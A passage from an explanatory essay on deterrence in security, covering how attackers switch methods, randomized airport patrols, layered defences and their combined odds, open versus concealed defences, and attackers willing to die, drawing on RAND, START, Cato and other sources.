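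At the stadium, dismissing the crooked steward leaves the banned man with the glasses as his remaining method. If the two cameras err independently, his best payoff at an afternoon match falls from 0.25 to 0.06, so the stadium is better off. But if he had been using the side door, nobody would have tried to fool the cameras before, and now somebody might. An attack rightly classed as unimportant can therefore become a real threat even if the attack itself hasn't improved.

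Removing an option can never make the attacker better off, but it can make the defender worse off if the attacker's next method does more harm. In *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, a paper for RAND, Morral and Jackson (2009) describe a related problem called risk transfer, in which deterring an attack on one target increases the danger to another, which the defender may value highly. START (2012), a review from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites studies in which tighter airport security often changed a group's target or tactic without reducing its overall violence.

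### Defences that attackers cannot predict

If attackers are cautious, defenders could deter them by keeping them uncertain. Morral and Jackson make a similar point in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, where they say that counterterrorism deters mainly through its "effects on terrorist views of utilities, disutilities, and uncertainty".

In 2007, Los Angeles airport began using a program to choose at random when and where police set up vehicle checkpoints. The aim, according to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008), was to make attackers less confident of success. ASIS International's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008) explains that software was needed because attackers usually watch a target before they strike, and guards who try to vary their own routines fall into patterns.

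Guarding at random works partly by worsening the attacker's odds, whether or not the attacker dislikes uncertainty. If one guard covers two gates on a fixed timetable, an attacker who has watched for a week can always use the empty one. If the guard picks a gate at random each hour, the attacker gets caught half the time, even if they know exactly how the guard chooses. Ambiguity aversion matters only when the attacker doesn't know how often each gate is guarded, and it deters only attackers who have it.

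Unpredictability hurts the spy far more than the spammer, who can keep trying until an attempt works. Raff and colleagues suggest that one way to counter the patterned hat is for the operator of a face recognition system to vary how close a match has to be. Someone who had tested the hat at one setting could then face a stricter one at the gate, though stricter settings would also cause more false alarms.

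Several layers of defence have a similar double effect. Issues in Science and Technology's *Countering Terrorism in Transportation* argues that layers deter terrorists because they dislike uncertainty and find it next to impossible to work out their overall chances. Layers also lower those chances. Five independent checks that each miss 46 percent of attackers would together miss only about one in 50. Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough* gives a terrorist group the same chance of successfully bombing an airliner from on board, using assumptions that favour the terrorists. For a hijacking it gives about one in 150. At one in 50, an attempt is worthwhile only if the loss from failure is less than a forty-ninth of the gain from success, which would put most people off even if they knew the odds exactly.

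Secrecy can even get in the way. A hidden camera may catch an intruder, but it can't discourage one who has no idea that it exists. Taquechel and Lewis (2012), in *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk*, measure deterrence as the proportional fall in an attacker's intent:

$$D=\frac{I_{\text{before}}-I_{\text{after}}}{I_{\text{before}}}$$

If a new defence cuts the probability that an attacker wants to hit a target from 40 to 10 percent, *D* is 75 percent. Nobody can observe an attacker's intent directly, but calculations from a model show that open defences can deter better than concealed ones under some conditions. A stadium might reasonably announce that it uses two face-recognition systems without saying which cameras run which.

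### Attackers who accept capture or death

Taquechel and Lewis's basic model multiplies the attacker's chance of success by the gain and includes no penalty for getting caught. Leaving out the penalty is unrealistic for a smuggler but may suit an attacker who expects to die and so has no punishment to fear.

An attacker who doesn't fear failure may still want a dependable method. A group with only three volunteers for a suicide attack, each with a one in 50 chance of succeeding, would have about a 6 percent chance of at least one success. It would do better to look for an easier target. Strong defences can therefore steer these attackers away from one place without stopping them.

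The Cato Institute expects such odds to mostly stop terrorists from targeting airliners. But START reports that stronger defences at airports and embassies did not stop al-Qaeda from trying, and that a group may accept several failures if it still expects to reach its larger goals. Even a failed attack gets publicity. START rates the evidence for this as anecdotal, but if it is right, a lower success rate may not be enough to deter attacks, for the same reason that Russia can gain from a fire that barely catches.

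Defenders can then try to make failures worth less to the attacker. START considers whether a society's calm after an attack deters the next one, and again finds only anecdotal support. Trager and Zagorcheva take a different approach in *Deterring Terrorism*, arguing that governments can deter even highly motivated terrorists from some actions by putting their political goals at risk. Someone ready to die for a cause may still hold back from an attack that would harm it.
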